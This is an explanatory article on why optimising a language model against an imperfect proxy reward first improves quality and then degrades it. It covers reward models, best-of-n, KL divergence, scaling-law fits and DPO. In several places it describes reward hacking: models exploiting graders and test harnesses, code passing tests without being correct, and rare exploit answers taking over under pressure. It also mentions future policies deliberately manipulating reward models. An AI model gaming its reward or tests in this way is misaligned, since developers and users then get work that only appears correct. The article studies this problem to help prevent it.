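# Why training a language model on an imperfect reward helps at first, and why the gains run out

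## What does it mean to put optimisation pressure on a language model?

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes answers, a scoring system grades them, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Developers apply it after pretraining, the long first stage of training in which the model learns to predict text. The score is called a proxy reward because it only approximates the goal, which is what the developers want, whether or not anyone can measure it. Optimisation pressure is how hard training pushes the model towards a higher proxy reward. A little pressure usually brings the model closer to the goal, but a lot can take it further away, so researchers need a way to measure how much they have applied.

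### From predicting text to answering prompts

A pretrained model continues whatever text it receives. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates this with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model from Meta, names George W. Bush and then continues with the governor of Florida, an executive order and other fragments typical of web pages. Tülu 3 405B, which is Llama 3.1 with further training, writes two sentences about Bush and stops. Both models had the fact, and their responses differ because their training rewarded different things. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) notes that predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) of a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

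Reinforcement learning trains a policy, which is a rule that gives a probability to every possible action in every situation. A pretrained language model is already a policy if the prompt counts as the situation and the whole answer as the action. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities that the model gives to each of its tokens in turn. Training can only promote answers that the model sometimes produces, so developers usually fine-tune it first on examples of good answers. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts for this stage of training InstructGPT, the OpenAI models whose recipe much later work copied. The starting policy is the model as it stands when reward training begins.

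### Where the score comes from

No formula computes how helpful an answer is, so developers ask people. Labellers see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then train a reward model, usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number, to predict those choices. The standard assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, ties the scores $r_A$ and $r_B$ of two answers to the chance that a judge prefers A:

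$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the labeller's actual choice. This penalty is about 0.13 if the network scores the preferred answer two points higher than the other, and about 2.13 if it scores it two points lower, so the large corrections come from pairs that the network ranks wrongly.

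The formula uses only the difference between the scores. Adding 100 to every score leaves every prediction unchanged, so a reward of 3.2 means nothing in isolation, and researchers have to fix the zero by convention. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) sets it at the average score of the human-written summaries in its dataset. The paper also reports how often people disagreed in their judgements. Labellers agreed with the researchers on 77% of a set of comparisons, and the researchers agreed with each other on 73%. A reward model trained on such data approximates judgements that only approximate the goal, and Lambert, in *Lecture 9*, therefore calls the model's accuracy "a proxy for a proxy".

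A verifiable reward replaces the reward model with a program that computes the score, for example by running unit tests on the model's code or comparing its final answer to a maths problem with the known one. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) lists both among its typical examples and notes that developers no longer need to train a reward model. Scoring also takes little compute and gives the same result every time. A verifiable reward is still a proxy, though typically a tighter one. A developer who rewards passing tests normally wants correct code, and code can pass a particular set of tests without being correct. Lambert describes models that exploit graders and test harnesses instead of solving the task. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, argues that the policy has no gap to exploit when the check is the goal, but that condition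 is hard to meet. A verifiable reward also requires a task that a program can check. Open-ended helpfulness mostly fails that requirement, which is why developers still use reward models. The training recipe for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, ends with a stage in which programs score the reasoning problems and reward models score the rest.

### One step of training

*ReSyn* (2026) describes the basic training loop for verifiable rewards. The training system picks a question, and the current model writes several answers, which differ because the model samples tokens at random. A verifier marks each answer 1 or 0. The algorithm changes the model's weights to make the answers marked 1 more likely and those marked 0 less likely.

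Suppose the policy writes eight answers to a prompt and two are right, so the average score is 0.25. An answer's advantage is its score minus the policy's average score on that prompt, which is +0.75 for each right answer and −0.25 for each wrong one. For each answer, the algorithm finds the direction in weight space that would make the answer more probable. It moves the weights along that direction in proportion to the advantage, or in the opposite direction if the advantage is negative. GRPO, an algorithm introduced by DeepSeek and popular for reasoning tasks, also divides by the spread of scores within the group, giving advantages of about +1.7 and −0.6. If all eight answers are right, or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to that step. With a reward model the process is the same, except that the scores are real numbers and a tie is unlikely.

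A single gradient step changes the model very little, so optimisation pressure builds up over many steps. According to Lambert, developers commonly take between one and four gradient steps on a batch of answers before drawing fresh ones from the updated policy, and the algorithms stop updating on an answer once its probability has moved far enough. A full run may go through thousands of batches or many more.

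This procedure updates the weights using only the scorer's number, not the goal that the number is meant to measure. GRPO applies that number equally to every token of the answer, so a high score reinforces the whole answer, including any wrong step that happened to lead to the right result.

### Best-of-n, and how far a policy has moved

Optimisation pressure can be applied without training. Best-of-n draws n answers from the starting policy, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. With n equal to 1, this is just the starting policy, and a larger n means more pressure. OpenAI, in a post on the mathematics of the method, calls it perhaps the simplest way to optimise a proxy. For WebGPT, a model that looked things up on the web before answering, keeping the best of 64 answers beat OpenAI's reinforcement learning version, possibly in part because the model could visit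 many more websites over 64 attempts.

Best-of-n leaves the weights alone, but the answers that come out follow a new distribution, and so one can ask how far it lies from the old one. The usual yardstick is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For a given prompt, with $\pi_0$ as the starting policy and $\pi$ as the new one, it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

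where the sum runs over all possible answers $y$. In words: take an answer from the new policy, ask how many times more likely it has become, take the logarithm, and average. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Two identical policies are 0 nats apart.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, use an example small enough to do by hand. A model has only two possible answers, one good and one bad, and gives each half the time. Best-of-2 returns the bad answer only when both draws are bad, so the new policy is 75% good and 25% bad. Its KL divergence from the starting policy is

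$$0.75 \log \frac{0.75}{0.5} + 0.25 \log \frac{0.25}{0.5} \approx 0.304 - 0.173 = 0.13 \text{ nats.}$$

Best-of-4 gives the good answer 94% of the time, at a KL divergence of 0.46 nats from the original model. No value of n can raise the divergence above log 2, about 0.69 nats, which is the value for a model that always gives the good answer.

Beirami and colleagues prove that $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which researchers had long treated as the exact KL divergence of best-of-n, is only an upper bound. In this example, with n = 1,000, the formula gives 5.9 nats, while the true figure is 0.69. The formula is close to the true value when each answer is so improbable that n draws hardly ever repeat one, as is likely for long answers, but it is far too high when only a few answers are possible. No such formula is available after reinforcement learning, so researchers estimate the divergence from samples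 of the trained policy.

Many recipes also use KL divergence to limit optimisation, by subtracting a multiple of it from the reward. Stiennon and colleagues say this penalty discourages the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer and keeps its answers similar to those on which the reward model was trained. Lambert notes that many recipes for reasoning models trained on verifiable rewards now leave the penalty out.

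### Why no gauge of pressure works everywhere

Researchers report optimisation pressure in training steps, in n (the number of samples in best-of-n sampling) or in KL divergence, mostly depending on which is available. Every training log records steps, and the experimenter chooses n. KL divergence applies to any method that produces a new distribution, so it seems to let researchers compare pressure across methods.

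Any of these measures can track optimisation pressure within one method and set-up, but they don't always agree across methods. The effect of a step depends on the algorithm and its settings. *REBEL* (2024) compares two algorithms over 2,000 steps on the same summarisation task. One of them, the widely used PPO, stayed closer to the starting policy for much of the run, though the two ended up at similar distances. The effect of a step also depends on model size. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found that a policy with 6 billion parameters had moved less, in nats, than one with 1.2 billion after the same number of steps. The n in best-of-n sampling can't be used to compare methods either, because it has no counterpart in reinforcement learning.

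Gao and colleagues conclude that the remaining measure, KL divergence, should not be used to compare the amount of optimisation between algorithms. They found that reinforcement learning produces far more divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement. Without a penalty, its divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, whereas under the usual formula for best-of-n, each doubling of n adds at most 0.69 nats. Best-of-n would need about 60,000 answers per prompt to reach 10 nats, a divergence that is routine in reinforcement learning. Some of reinforcement learning's divergence may contribute nothing to the improvement, because a policy can drift in ways that affect no reward, such as a changed turn of phrase. Conversely, a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal while adding little divergence.

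The two methods looked much more alike when optimisation was measured by the proxy reward itself. I think it would be a mistake to rely on this measure too heavily, though, because each reward model has its own scale, so it can only compare runs that use the same reward model.

### Four things that look alike

The popular form of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." People apply it to several different events in a training run, and what a developer should do next depends on which one has occurred. To tell them apart, one needs a gold reward, a trusted score that is not used in training and that stands in for the goal in an experiment. The figures below are invented, with the training reward and the gold reward on the same scale.

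| Training steps | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| 200 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 300 | 3.0 | 0.8 |

At step 100, the proxy reward has risen by 1.0 and the gold reward by 0.7. The model has improved, but the proxy reward in the training log overstates the gain. Over the next 100 steps, the gold reward rises by only another 0.3, though a developer with compute to spare might well continue training. Over-optimisation begins after step 200, when the gold reward falls while the proxy reward keeps rising. The model at step 300 is still better than the starting policy, so comparing only those two would show an improvement and miss the decline.

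Researchers use the word "over-optimisation" loosely. Gao and colleagues define it by the harm to the true objective, but in places they measure it by the gap between the proxy and gold scores. In the table, that gap is already there at step 100. Such a gap can exist even if the gold reward never falls.

Overfitting is a different problem, because it can occur even with a perfect measure. The model gets better at the prompts it trained on and worse at new ones, as measured by the same score. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports a likely case. The model learned to write programs in Dafny, and its reward came from the language's verifier, which checks that code meets its specification. By the last checkpoint, the reward had risen to 0.752 on training problems but fallen to 0.539 on held-out problems. Researchers can detect overfitting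 by scoring the model on new prompts with the proxy reward, without needing a gold reward.

Over-optimisation differs from overfitting in that the gains can carry over to prompts the model has never seen. Lambert explains in *Over Optimization* that the model really does improve at the proxy objective, but that objective was not quite the right one. More training prompts may therefore cure overfitting without reducing over-optimisation. The distinction is partly a matter of definition, because the score on a finite set of prompts can be treated as a proxy for the score on all prompts. Gao and colleagues therefore class overfitting as a special case of Goodhart's law. The two problems can also compound. A reward model can overfit the comparisons it trained on, which is why developers commonly train it for a single pass through the data. Any quirks it picks up from overfitting become part of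 the score that the policy then learns to raise.

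## What happens to real quality as the pressure increases?

In the best-known experiments, quality rises at first, levels off and then falls while the proxy reward keeps climbing. Researchers plot this curve by measuring the gold reward for a series of policies under increasing pressure. Human judgements are the most convincing gold reward, but a smooth curve requires a great many of them, so the most detailed measurements use a second reward model instead. These experiments date from 2020 to 2024 and used models far less capable than those of 2026, so they are not a reliable guide to the point at which quality starts to fall in today's models.

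### What human judges saw

Stiennon and colleagues tested how far they could optimise a summarisation policy before their reward model's scores became useless. They used PPO to train a range of policies against an early version of the reward model, varying the KL penalty so that some moved much further from the starting policy than others. One reached a KL divergence of 250, which no feasible best-of-n could match. Labellers then compared the policies' summaries of Reddit posts with the human-written ones in the dataset. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, labellers liked the summaries less than the reward model predicted, and eventually their preference for the summaries fell as the predicted quality rose.

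The same paper has an early sign that optimizing a better proxy improves quality for longer. When the researchers picked the best of n summaries using ROUGE, a standard automatic metric that measures word overlap with a reference summary, quality peaked sooner than with any of their reward models, and at a much lower level. ROUGE agreed with labellers on about 57% of comparisons between summaries from models trained only on examples. On summaries from the policy trained with human feedback, its agreement fell to about 50%, no better than chance, while the reward models still managed 62%.

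WebGPT improved under much lighter pressure. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues trained a web-browsing version of GPT-3, first by imitating people and then with human feedback. OpenAI's 2022 post uses the 175-billion-parameter version as its worked example of best-of-n. Keeping the best of only four answers gave a significant boost in human preference. By the usual formula, best-of-4 is at most 0.64 nats from the starting policy, and best-of-64 is at most 3.2. In summarisation and the other settings OpenAI had studied, reinforcement learning typically reached about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall. Nats from the two methods aren't interchangeable, but WebGPT clearly improved while staying close to its starting policy.

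A curve over n looks expensive to measure, because each point seems to need its own batch of samples. OpenAI's post describes a way round this. Draw N answers once and rank them by proxy reward, with rank 1 the worst. For any n up to N, imagine every possible group of n answers from this pool, and count how often each answer would be the winner of its group. The answer at rank i wins whenever the other n − 1 members all come from the i − 1 answers below it, so the estimated quality of best-of-n is

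$$\hat R(n) = \sum_{i=n}^{N} \frac{\binom{i-1}{n-1}}{\binom{N}{n}}\, R_i$$

where $R_i$ is the trusted score of the answer at rank i. With four answers and n = 2 there are six pairs. The top answer wins three of them, the next wins two and the third wins one, so their trusted scores get weights of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. One pool of judged answers therefore yields the whole curve up to n = N.

Another way to save effort is to split the human comparisons in half and train a reward model on each half. The policy trains against one, and the other serves as a check. Lambert describes a 2022 experiment of this kind by Bai and colleagues, in which improvements in the first reward model's score stopped carrying over to the second's after about 150,000 training samples. This check is weaker than it looks because both halves come from the same labellers. If those labellers tend to like long answers, both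 reward models will probably learn to score long answers higher, and the two scores will keep rising together.

### A reward model in place of the judges

Gao and colleagues replaced human judgement with the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, treating its scores as the true reward, which they called the gold reward. The policy, a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 model fine-tuned on human demonstrations, generated pairs of answers to a broad range of instructions. The researchers used the gold model to label 100,000 of these pairs, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as preferred. They kept back 10% of the pairs for validation and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They also trained two smaller models but dropped them because their accuracy was close to chance.

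They then optimised the policy against each proxy, by best-of-n and by PPO, and scored the results with the gold model, which, unlike human judges, could score as many answers as they liked. They shifted all scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to a variance of one. A gold reward of 1 is therefore one standard deviation above the starting policy's average.

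For both methods the gold reward rose and later fell. To describe the curves, the researchers measured distance by the square root of the KL divergence:

$$d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)}$$

Because d is the square root of the KL divergence, doubling d quadruples the KL divergence. The square root is a natural choice because KL divergence grows with the square of a small change to the policy, so d behaves more like an ordinary distance.

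### The curve for best-of-n

For best-of-n, the gold reward followed

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\,d)$$

where a and b are constants that depend on the proxy. The constant a sets how fast quality rises at the start, and b sets how strongly the losses build up with distance. The slope of this curve is $a - 2bd$, which reaches zero at $d = a/2b$. The peak therefore lies at $a^2/4b^2$ nats, and the gold reward there is $a^2/4b$. At twice that value of d, or four times the nats, the gold reward is back at zero and the model is no better than when it started.

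Suppose a = 1 and b = 0.25, which are round numbers for illustration, not values from the paper. The gold reward then peaks at 1 when d = 2, which is a KL divergence of 4 nats. Under the usual formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n, that corresponds to choosing the best of about 147 answers.

| Answers per prompt (n) | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
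| 2 | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 1.78 | 0.99 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Most of the gain in quality comes from the first few answers. Drawing two answers per prompt gives 39% of the largest possible gain and drawing four gives 64%, while going from 64 to 147 adds about 1%. Quality then declines slowly as the number of answers grows, and a developer would have to draw 60,000 per prompt to lose a third of the gain. With these constants, drawing seven times as many answers as it takes to reach the peak lowers quality by 5% and uses seven times the compute.

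The formula has passed a fairly strict test. Gao and colleagues settled on it when they had data only up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats. They then ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the gold reward well. The proxy reward was harder to predict. It rose roughly in proportion to d, but a straight line fitted badly, and predictions from the early part of the curve were too low at higher KL divergence.

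### The curve for reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning needed a different formula:

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

The constants here have their own values and can't be carried over from best-of-n. The slope is $a - b - b\log d$, which is zero when $\log d = a/b - 1$. The peak is therefore at

$$d = e^{\,a/b - 1}, \qquad R = b\,e^{\,a/b - 1}$$

With a = 1 and b = 0.5, for instance, the gold reward peaks at 1.36 when d = 2.72, a KL divergence of 7.4 nats. The gain disappears entirely at $e$ times the peak's d, which is about 7.4 times its KL divergence, compared with four times for best-of-n. The logarithm makes the decline gentler, which fits the paper's observation that reinforcement learning needs more KL divergence both to improve the policy and to degrade it.

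Gao and colleagues also fitted this formula to the early part of each run and used it to predict the rest. This was a weaker test than the one for best-of-n, because only the best-of-n formula came before the data used to test it.

The formula has a flaw where the early gains occur. As d approaches zero, $-\log d$ grows without limit, and so does the slope. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, the formula gives a gold reward of 0.22 at d = 0.1. That is 16% of the peak gain at a distance of one hundredth of a nat, when the policy has hardly changed. The researchers note that the formula probably doesn't hold near the origin, and they looked for a replacement. Using $\log(1 + d)$ instead of $\log d$ makes the initial slope finite, but the predictions at greater distances were substantially worse. Using a power of d also fixes the problem but adds a third constant, and the best-fitting powers were so small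 that the curve was almost the same as with the logarithm.

So a developer can't use the formula to predict how much the first hundred steps of reinforcement learning will help. It describes how quality rises toward its peak and then falls. The best-of-n formula has a finite slope at the origin, but best-of-n changes the policy in a different way than reinforcement learning does.

The two methods also differed when Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead of KL divergence. Early on, reinforcement learning needed a larger increase in proxy reward than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward, but its gold reward later peaked higher. A developer who compared the two after a small amount of optimisation would have picked best-of-n and missed the better final result.

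### What moved the peak

With the policy and the amount of data held fixed, b shrank smoothly as the proxy reward model grew, for both methods. For reinforcement learning, a single value of a fitted every size, so b accounted for all the difference between a small reward model and a large one. Because b is in the exponent of the peak formula, a modest change in it has a large effect. Lowering it from 0.5 to 0.4 in the example above moves the peak from 7.4 nats to 20 and raises the gain from 1.36 to 1.79.

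These trends were regular enough for the researchers to predict the peak for a given size of reward model. They also suggest that accuracy may understate how much a reward model has improved. Stiennon and colleagues had found that doubling a reward model's size raised its accuracy on held-out comparisons by only about 1.8%, and that doubling its data added about 1.1%. These gains may have a much larger effect on how far a policy can be trained before its real quality falls, though nobody measured both in the same experiment.

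More data also helped, though the pattern was less regular. Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons used to train a 12-million-parameter reward model and found that more comparisons led to higher gold scores and a smaller loss from over-optimisation. Below about 2,000 comparisons, however, reward models of every size did little better than chance, and optimising against them brought little improvement. An early gain therefore depends on the proxy carrying some information about the goal.

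Training on more comparisons improved the reward model more than repeating the same ones. A reward model that always gives both answers an equal chance has a loss of log 2, about 0.693. One pass over 2,000 comparisons lowered the loss to 0.686. Four passes over the same comparisons lowered it to 0.684 but didn't change the gold score. One pass over 8,000 comparisons, which takes as many training steps as those four passes, lowered the loss to 0.655 and gave a substantially better gold score. The researchers also found weak evidence that reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons withstand optimisation equally well, whether they reached that loss through size or more data. Larger reward models did not pass the 2,000-comparison threshold noticeably earlier, but this contradicted other results inside OpenAI, and the researchers say it could be a quirk of the set-up.

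When Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, both reached their peak gold score at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold reward. The bigger policy started from a higher gold score and gained less. The result held with reward models of 12 million and 3 billion parameters. This suggests that a bigger policy does not find the reward model's flaws sooner, but Gao and colleagues tested only two policy sizes and list a fuller study as future work.

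The KL penalty, the standard safeguard, did not improve the trade-off between gold reward and KL divergence. Runs with different penalties fell on the same curve, and a stronger penalty only made the run settle at an earlier point on it, so a developer could have got the same gold reward by stopping sooner. At a given KL divergence, the penalty raised the proxy reward but not the gold reward, which widened the gap between them. Lambert writes in his textbook that a higher penalty reduces over-optimisation at a given KL distance. These measurements don't support that claim, although Gao and colleagues warn that their result may be particularly sensitive to the training settings. PPO also limits how far the policy can move from its own recent versions, and this seemed to cause less over-optimisation than the explicit penalty did. Gao and colleagues do not know why.

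Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate what would happen if developers gathered fresh comparisons and trained a new reward model partway through. If a run covers its distance d in k equal rounds, and each round starts again with the same a and b, each earns $(d/k)(a - b\log(d/k))$. The total is

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d + b\log k)$$

so the extra rounds add $b\,d\log k$. Taken literally, k rounds multiply the best attainable gain by k, and a hundred rounds would make the model a hundred times better. The authors note that the result can hold only up to some number of rounds. It assumes that each new reward model is as good a guide as the first, and that the formula still works over very short distances, which is where it breaks down. They did not run the experiment.

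### How much the gold reward misses

All these curves are averages over many questions. The paper also shows the winning answers to one riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", as n grows, with a 12-million-parameter reward model as the proxy.

| n | Answer with the highest proxy reward | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a muddled passage about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
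| 10 | a sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | a tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | a bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | a pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The policy had produced the right answer, the sponge, by the tenth draw, but the proxy then scored a tornado higher. So far this is typical over-optimisation, but the gold reward then recovers and ends up higher for the pothole than for the sponge. The pothole is therefore the best answer in the table by the experiment's own standard, though few human judges would agree.

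Gao and colleagues name this mismatch between the gold reward and what people want as the main limitation of their work. The experiment measures only the harm that comes from the proxy departing from the gold model. It misses any harm from the gold model departing from what people want, so real quality could peak earlier than the measured gold reward. The proxies also resemble their gold model more than they would resemble a person, since all of them are GPT-3 models, and the paper lists correlation between reward models as a reason the results might not transfer. The labels were also unusually clean because the gold model's labels never contradicted each other, whereas human labellers often disagree.

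"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" studies one environment with mostly default PPO settings, though it reports similar-looking curves on WebGPT. It also advises against extrapolating to more capable systems, because the policies it tested were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately and the trends may break down for models that can.

### Training without a separate reward model

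Since 2023 many developers have used methods that skip the reward model. The best known is Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO, which trains the policy directly on pairs of answers that people have already compared. For a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, it minimises

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_0(y_w)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_0(y_l)}\right)$$

where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1 + e^{-x})$. This is the loss for training a reward model under the Bradley–Terry assumption, with one substitution. In place of an answer's score stands β times the logarithm of how much more likely the answer has become since the start of training. The policy thus serves as its own reward model.

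The constant β controls how far the policy moves, and a small β amounts to a large KL budget. Giving the preferred answer a two-point lead requires the logarithms to differ by 4 when β = 0.5 and by 40 when β = 0.05, which takes a much larger change in the probabilities.

DPO has no separate network for the policy to exploit, and it never scores new answers from the policy. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) still found over-optimisation. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues trained Pythia models, a family of open research models, with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 comparisons from the same Reddit summarisation data that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. They tried seven values of β and, besides DPO, two related methods called IPO and SLiC. IPO aims for a fixed margin between the two answers instead of an ever wider one, and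 SLiC stops widening the margin once it is large enough. GPT-4 judged the summaries against the human-written ones.

With all three methods, the win rate followed the familiar pattern of rising and then falling as the KL budget grew. Many runs did best a quarter of the way through their first pass over the data, after about 23,000 comparisons, and then got worse as their KL divergence kept increasing. The decline began before the policy had seen any comparison twice, so memorising repeated examples can't have caused it. A smaller set of runs with another model, Gemma 2 2B, and a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness showed similar trends.

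Model size mattered more than it had in Gao and colleagues' experiments. The 1-billion-parameter model moved furthest from its starting point and began to deteriorate almost immediately, whereas the 6.9-billion-parameter model held up better and, with IPO, showed little or no over-optimisation. The two findings are compatible because Gao and colleagues enlarged the policy while keeping the reward model fixed. In DPO the policy is also the reward model, so enlarging one enlarges the other, and the earlier work had also found that with a larger reward model, the policy could move further before quality peaked.

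Rafailov and colleagues fitted the formula for reinforcement learning to their win rates and found that its typical error was half that of a quadratic in KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, which is essentially the formula for best-of-n, did about as well. The data therefore support a rise and fall in win rate as d increases, but don't settle which formula is right. The win rates are also noisy, with a standard error of about three percentage points, because each comes from only 256 prompts. And GPT-4 judged the responses in place of human readers, just as the gold reward model did.

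The training statistics did not predict the decline. A developer using DPO can check how often the policy's implied scores rank the preferred answer above the rejected one, and can watch the loss fall. For DPO and SLiC, this ranking accuracy had little or no correlation with the win rate. IPO showed a weak correlation, but only because bigger models had both higher accuracy and higher win rates, and it disappeared among models of the same size. The loss was no better than ranking accuracy at predicting the win rate.

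## Why does a small push on the proxy reward raise the goal?

A small push helps when, among the model's current answers, those with higher proxy scores tend to be better. The proxy can be wrong about many individual answers and still meet this condition. A few lines of algebra give the exact condition for an idealised form of training. Real training only approximates that ideal, and Ye and Benton have measured how accurate the prediction is in practice.

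### The rate of improvement is a covariance

Take a single prompt. Write $r(y)$ for the proxy reward of an answer $y$ and $g(y)$ for its value to the goal. Suppose that training multiplies the probability of each answer by $e^{t\,r(y)}$ and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

$$\pi_t(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{t\,r(y)}}{Z(t)}, \qquad Z(t) = \sum_y \pi_0(y)\,e^{t\,r(y)}$$

Here $t$ is the optimisation pressure, and $t = 0$ gives the starting policy. Many training recipes maximise the reward minus $λ$ times the KL divergence from the starting policy, and the exponential form is the exact optimum of that objective. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) builds on this known result. In its notation $t = 1/λ$, so halving $λ$ doubles $t$.

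To see how probabilities change with t, take the logarithm of the formula and differentiate. The term $t\,r(y)$ contributes $r(y)$, and the term $-\log Z(t)$ contributes minus the average proxy reward under the current policy, which gives

$$\frac{d\pi_t(y)}{dt} = \pi_t(y)\,\big(r(y) - \mathbb{E}_t[r]\big)$$

The bracket is the answer's advantage. Answers that score above the policy's current average gain probability, and the rest lose it. Multiplying both sides by $g(y)$ and summing over all answers gives the rate at which the goal's expected value changes:

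$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\mathbb{E}_t[g] = \mathbb{E}_t[g\,r] - \mathbb{E}_t[g]\,\mathbb{E}_t[r] = \mathrm{Cov}_t(g, r)$$

The goal therefore rises exactly while its covariance with the proxy is positive, which happens when answers with above-average proxy scores also tend to have above-average value. The subscript means that these averages are taken over the current policy's answers. The derivation does not require t to be small, but predicting the gain from the starting covariance alone does.

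If we replace $g$ with $r$, the covariance becomes the variance of the proxy reward, which is never negative, so the proxy keeps rising whatever happens to the goal. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) uses the same identity to describe runs in which the proxy improves while the true value stalls or falls.

The proxy only needs a positive covariance with the goal, which helps explain why crude proxies work for a while. Choosing summaries by ROUGE improved them at first, even though ROUGE agreed with labellers only a little more often than chance. The reward models that Gao and colleagues trained on very few comparisons brought little improvement, presumably because their covariance with the gold reward was close to zero.

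The size of the gain depends on the covariance, which equals $\rho\,\sigma_g\,\sigma_r$, the correlation multiplied by the spread of each score. A proxy that ranks every answer correctly but gives them all nearly the same score has a small $\sigma_r$, so the goal rises slowly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove a version of this for training by gradient steps in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* Their lower bound on the time needed for a given improvement scales as the inverse cube root of the proxy's variance, so a thousandfold drop in variance raises the bound tenfold. In their experiments, with models of up to 8 billion parameters, training on a proxy with a higher variance could produce a better model than training on the ground-truth reward.

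In the idealised case, the proxy's spread affects only how long the improvement takes. For small t the KL divergence is about $t^2\sigma_r^2/2$, and substituting this into the gain $t\,\rho\,\sigma_g\,\sigma_r$ leaves

$$\text{gain} \approx \sqrt{2}\,\rho\,\sigma_g\,d$$

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, as in Gao and colleagues' curves. The proxy's spread has cancelled. What remains is a straight line through the origin, the same shape that their best-of-n formula has at short distances, with a slope that depends on how well the proxy and the goal agree.

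### An example with three kinds of answer

Suppose a model gives three kinds of answer to a prompt. Weak answers have probability 0.600 and score 0 on both the proxy reward and the goal. Good answers have probability 0.399 and score 1 on both. Exploits have probability 0.001 and score 2 on the proxy reward but −1 on the goal. These numbers are invented for illustration.

At the start, the average proxy reward is 0.401, the average goal value is 0.398, and the average of their product is 0.397. Their covariance is therefore 0.397 − 0.401 × 0.398 = 0.237. The rest follows from the formula for $\pi_t$.

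| t | Weak | Good | Exploit | Expected proxy | Expected goal | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.399 | 0.001 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.237 |
| 1 | 0.355 | 0.641 | 0.004 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.219 |
| 2 | 0.167 | 0.818 | 0.015 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.106 |
| 3 | 0.067 | 0.889 | 0.045 | 0.98 | 0.84 | −0.026 |
| 4 | 0.024 | 0.859 | 0.118 | 1.09 | 0.74 | −0.187 |
| 6 | 0.002 | 0.496 | 0.502 | 1.50 | −0.01 | −0.499 |
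| 8 | 0.000 | 0.118 | 0.882 | 1.88 | −0.76 | −0.208 |

The goal peaks at about 0.85 near t = 2.8, where the covariance crosses zero. The goal falls back to its starting level soon after t = 5, and by t = 8 the model mostly produces exploits.

The exploit is present from the start, and its share grows faster than that of the good answers at every value of t. It does little harm early on because it is so rare. Good answers contribute 0.144 to the starting covariance of 0.237, and weak answers contribute 0.096 because making them rarer also helps. Exploits subtract 0.002.

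A straight line extended at the starting rate predicts a goal value of 0.64 at t = 1, which is almost exactly right. At t = 3 it predicts 1.11, which is higher than the value of the best available answer. A high starting correlation between the proxy and the goal isn't much reassurance that the gains will continue, either. The correlation here starts at 0.98, about as high as anyone could hope for in a reward model, but falls to 0.92 at t = 1 and 0.62 at t = 2 before turning negative.

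An early gain isn't guaranteed either. If the starting policy gave weak answers 60% of the time, good answers 30% and exploits 10%, the covariance between proxy and goal would be zero. If exploits replaced a few of the good answers, the goal would fall from the first step.

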